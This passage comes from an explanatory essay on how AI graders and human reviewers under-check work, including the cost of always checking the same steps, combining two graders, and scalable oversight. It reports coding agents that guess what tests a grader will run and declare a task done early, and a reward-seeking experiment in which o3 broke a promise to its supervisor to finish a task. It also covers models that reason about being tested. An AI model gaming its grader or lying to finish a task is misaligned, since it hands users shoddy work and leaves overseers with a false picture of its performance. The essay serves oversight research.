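During training, a requirement that the grader never checks does more damage than one it skips at random. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the grader checks five of them. If it always checks the same five, a model can ignore the other five without lowering its grade. If it picks five at random for each attempt, a model that ignores one requirement fails half the time, and a model that ignores two fails 78% of the time. At first, both graders miss half of all single faults. After training, the first grader may miss far more than half, because the model has learned to meet only the requirements that grader checks.

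Random checking doesn't guarantee complete work either. As in the solver-auditor game, it deters skipped work only if the expected penalty is large enough. With a strong length penalty, a model could still do better by ignoring a rarely checked requirement.

There is little direct evidence of how much models improve when they are trained with better grading. VeriCUA's trained Judge gave the agent only a slight advantage, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their evaluators to improve an agent.

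### Agents that guess how they will be graded

Before starting a task, a model might also work out that its grader is shallow. Yuqian Fu (2026), in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, reports seeing this while training and evaluating large coding agents. An agent would reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task finished as soon as they passed. It left unusual cases untested and didn't meet the real requirement.

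Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole, such as by rewriting the tests. These agents broke no rule, but they did only as much as they expected the grader to demand. In Simon's terms, the agent's guess about the grader sets its aspiration level. Fu says making the agent continue in a loop or training it on better examples helps a lot, and that the problem tends to get worse in larger models, but gives no figures for either claim.

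Fu's explanation is "reward-seeking", a term from joint work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and received a coding task that required that tool.

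The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader affected the late version's behavior much more than the early version's.

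A similar experiment used harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less. The evidence was mixed on the set where agents solved programming exercises, which is probably the closest to Fu's setting. All of this comes from one training run of an older model, on mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues predict that reward-seeking will grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, they list as an open question whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align.

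These experiments also didn't measure early stopping. In the promise experiment, a model that believed the grader rewarded finishing did more to finish, even if that meant lying. Reward-seeking could therefore make an agent more thorough if it expects a strict grader. Fu's explanation also requires that the agent believes the grader checks little and does less as a result.

Fu also argues that agents stop early partly because they sense they are being tested. The evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), in which OpenAI analyzed o3's written reasoning during the same kind of training. On tests of alignment, the share of responses that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On difficult engineering tasks, which are more like Fu's, it stayed at zero. Reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, a broader category, rose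 on both. In at least one test, this reasoning became more common while the total length stayed about the same, so the model wasn't simply writing more.

OpenAI's analysis supports the claim that training can make a model think more about its grader, but it doesn't show that the model then tests its work less. Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations, although a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

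A direct experiment could use Højmark and colleagues' method. Researchers would teach one copy of a model that graders run three basic tests while users want every unusual case covered, and teach another copy that graders run hundreds of hidden tests while users want a quick draft. They would then give both copies the same programming tasks and count the cases each one tested and the faults left in its code. If the first copy tested fewer cases, its belief about the grader would be a likely cause.

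Other evidence suggests that agents often stop too late. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents tasks they couldn't finish without help, for example because the source folder was read-only. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent found enough evidence to tell that it needed help, but in 34.0% it continued until its 80-step budget ran out. Giving agents a tool for asking a person for help reduced that share to 6.7%.

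Training agents to complete tasks could lead them to stop too early when a passing test is easy to get, and too late when no passing test is possible. This is only a guess, but if it is right, telling agents to try harder could fix the early stopping and make the late stopping worse.

Dong and colleagues found that the agent had stopped too early in only 8 of 122 genuine failures, while in 36 it had kept repeating an action that did nothing. But their sample couldn't include the cases that worry Fu, where an agent stops early and still satisfies a lenient evaluator, because those would have counted as successes.

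The same problem could affect AI graders, since developers train and test them too. A grader that expects developers to score only its final verdicts, or only whether it catches certain kinds of planted errors, might check just enough to score well.

### Two graders and ten steps

How much a second grader helps depends on which parts of the solution it checks. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a single fault, which is equally likely to be in any of them. Two graders check five steps each and always recognize the fault if they check the step that contains it. The table shows how often the faulty solution passes under two rules for combining their verdicts.

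| How the graders choose steps | Missed if one objection is enough to reject | Missed if both must object |
|---|---|---|
| Both check the same five | 50% | 50% |
| Each chooses five at random | 25% | 75% |
| They divide the ten steps | 0% | 100% |

Dividing the steps between two graders is best if one objection is enough to reject the work. Developers sometimes require both graders to object in order to reduce false alarms, but dividing the steps is then useless because only one grader sees the faulty step.

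Dividing the steps between graders can't make up for weak graders. If each grader recognizes only 60% of the faults in the steps it checks, two graders that split ten steps will still miss 40% of the faults, the same share as a single grader that checks all ten equally well.

Two copies of one model with the same prompt may well choose similar steps, which would put them closer to the first row than the second. Different models may overlap less, although the evidence described earlier is mixed. A developer can assign the steps rather than leave the overlap to chance.

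A second grader may also check less because it knows about the first. Suppose 10% of solutions contain a fault, and both graders use the 6% rule from the stopping formula. The first finds nothing in five steps and passes the work. The probability of a fault is now 5.3%, so a second grader that knows this passes the work without checking anything. Together, the two graders still miss half the faults. Hiding the first verdict from the second grader would prevent this and keep the first score from influencing the second.

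### People above AI graders

Someone who reviews an AI grader's verdicts faces a similar choice. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI system and accept the result, or give it to the system and check. The task could be grading. If the worker delegates, the probability of a correct result is

*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) × *φ* × *p*<sub>w</sub>

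where *p*<sub>a</sub> is the probability that the AI is right, *φ* is the probability that the worker detects an AI error, and *p*<sub>w</sub> is the probability that the worker gets it right when redoing the task. More checking raises *φ* but costs effort, and each additional bit of effort helps less.

In this model, a small improvement in the AI can make the results worse. Suppose a correct result is worth 14 points more to the worker than a wrong one, and the worker can't detect the AI's errors. A worker who does the job alone is right 75% of the time but loses one point to effort, so working alone is worth 14 × 0.75 − 1 = 9.5 points. When the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating is worth 14 × 0.65 = 9.1 points, so the worker does the job alone. When the AI improves to 70%, delegating is worth 9.8 points, so the worker delegates everything and the share of correct results falls from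 75% to 70%.

Workers who can detect errors may stop checking as well. Suppose each error they catch is worth 8 points after subtracting the effort of redoing the work, and the first 0.1 points of checking effort would reveal 10% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, that effort gains the worker 0.16 points on average, so checking is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the gain is only 0.08 points, which is less than the effort, so the worker doesn't check at all. This can be sensible for the worker but bad for an employer who loses much more from a mistake.

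Huang and colleagues use data from a clinician who read chest X-rays to show how to estimate the model's values, not to test the theory. The clinician was fully correct on 17 of 38 cases when working alone and on 15 with the AI's output, which was fully correct on 14. Working with the AI took about a third less time. The researchers estimate that the clinician put considerable effort into checking but detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors, so these figures aren't good evidence of satisficing.

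One remedy in the model is to reward checking that an employer can observe. Rewarding reviewers for time spent might only slow them down, as warnings did with fast survey respondents, but a reward for catching planted errors would target the checking itself, provided reviewers also lose something for false alarms.

### Too much work, or work that is too hard

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that in practice the main problem is quantity. An AI system might write thousands of changes to a company's software. A person could work out whether any one change is harmful by studying the code, the tests and the record of how the system wrote it, but doing this for every change would be impractical.

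If reviewers have 1,000 hours for 10,000 changes, they can spend an average of six minutes on each. A fault that takes an hour to find will usually get through, although finding it is well within their ability. With better methods, reviewers could find subtler faults in the same amount of time. Better methods could also improve training, because a model that learns efficiently may benefit more from a few slow, careful judgments than from many quick ones.

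The other view is that the harder problem is work that overseers can't judge no matter how much effort they make. A system that knows much more than its reviewers might take an action whose harmful effects they wouldn't recognize even after months of study. Shlegeris accepts that this can happen but thinks it matters less for the first transformative AI systems, which may not be much smarter than people. The two sides disagree partly because they have different future systems in mind.

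The formula for the catch rate, *e* × *c* × *d*, makes the disagreement more precise. More money can buy access to evidence (*e*) and more checks (*c*), but it can't raise the catch rate above *d*, the share of faults that overseers recognize when they examine them. If *d* is 10%, overseers who check everything still miss 90% of the faults.

Satisficing complicates the first view because a budget sets only the maximum amount of checking an overseer can do. A reviewer with an hour may stop after six minutes, and a grader with 8,000 tokens may use them to praise the layout. In such cases, doubling the budget adds little checking. Developers who want to know how oversight improves with a larger budget have to measure which parts of the work the overseer examined, as well as the budget itself.

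For the second view, satisficing means that a miss is weak evidence that the work was too hard. A warning helped Gemini a lot with the incomplete record of internet standards, but anyone who had seen only its results without the warning might have concluded that the task was beyond it. Changing the instructions or dividing the work is a fairly easy way to look for unused ability before drawing that conclusion.

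The two problems can also be hard to tell apart because, as Krosnick's theory holds, difficulty can cause low effort. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who is bad at detecting errors gains little from checking and may stop altogether. An observer who saw that the worker spent no time checking might pay for more hours, even though the worker would find few errors in them.

Planted errors help separate these cases only when somebody knows the right verdict. A developer can hide a wrong multiple in a divisibility problem and see whether the grader finds it. But if an AI system produces a design that nobody can judge, the developer can't be sure which changes would make it worse, and can plant only errors people already understand. A grader might catch all of those and still pass the design without examining the parts that matter most.
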